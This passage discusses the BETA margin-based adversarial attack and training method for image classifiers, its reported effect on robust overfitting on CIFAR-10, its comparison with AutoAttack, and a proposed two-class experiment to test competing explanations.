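The attack succeeds if the largest margin it finds is positive. If an exact search found no positive margin, that would prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, but in practice the search uses a limited number of gradient steps and can miss a perturbation that does. The attack also needs a separate search for each wrong class, which makes nine per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

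Robey and colleagues report that networks trained with BETA on CIFAR-10 don't suffer from robust overfitting and are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong loss for the attack. As a test attack, BETA also matched AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy. In the version of this comparison in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), BETA used 30 iterations and a single restart, whereas AutoAttack ran four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts.

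If BETA does eliminate robust overfitting, as reported, that counts against the theory that non-smoothness causes it. The standard adversarial loss is continuous in the weights, whereas BETA's training loss can jump when the attacker switches between two perturbations that have the same margin but different cross-entropies. BETA's training problem can therefore be less smooth than the standard one.

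But a poorly chosen attack loss doesn't obviously explain robust overfitting either. Training against cross-entropy attacks keeps making the network more robust on the training images, but this robustness eventually stops carrying over to new images. The mismatch between cross-entropy and error is present from the first epoch, so it's unclear why it would cause a change later in training.

A two-class experiment could help separate the two explanations. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin of the wrong class, so the same perturbation maximizes both. BETA and an exact cross-entropy attack would therefore be the same. If robust overfitting still appeared in a two-class problem with a strong attack, the choice of attack loss couldn't be its cause there.
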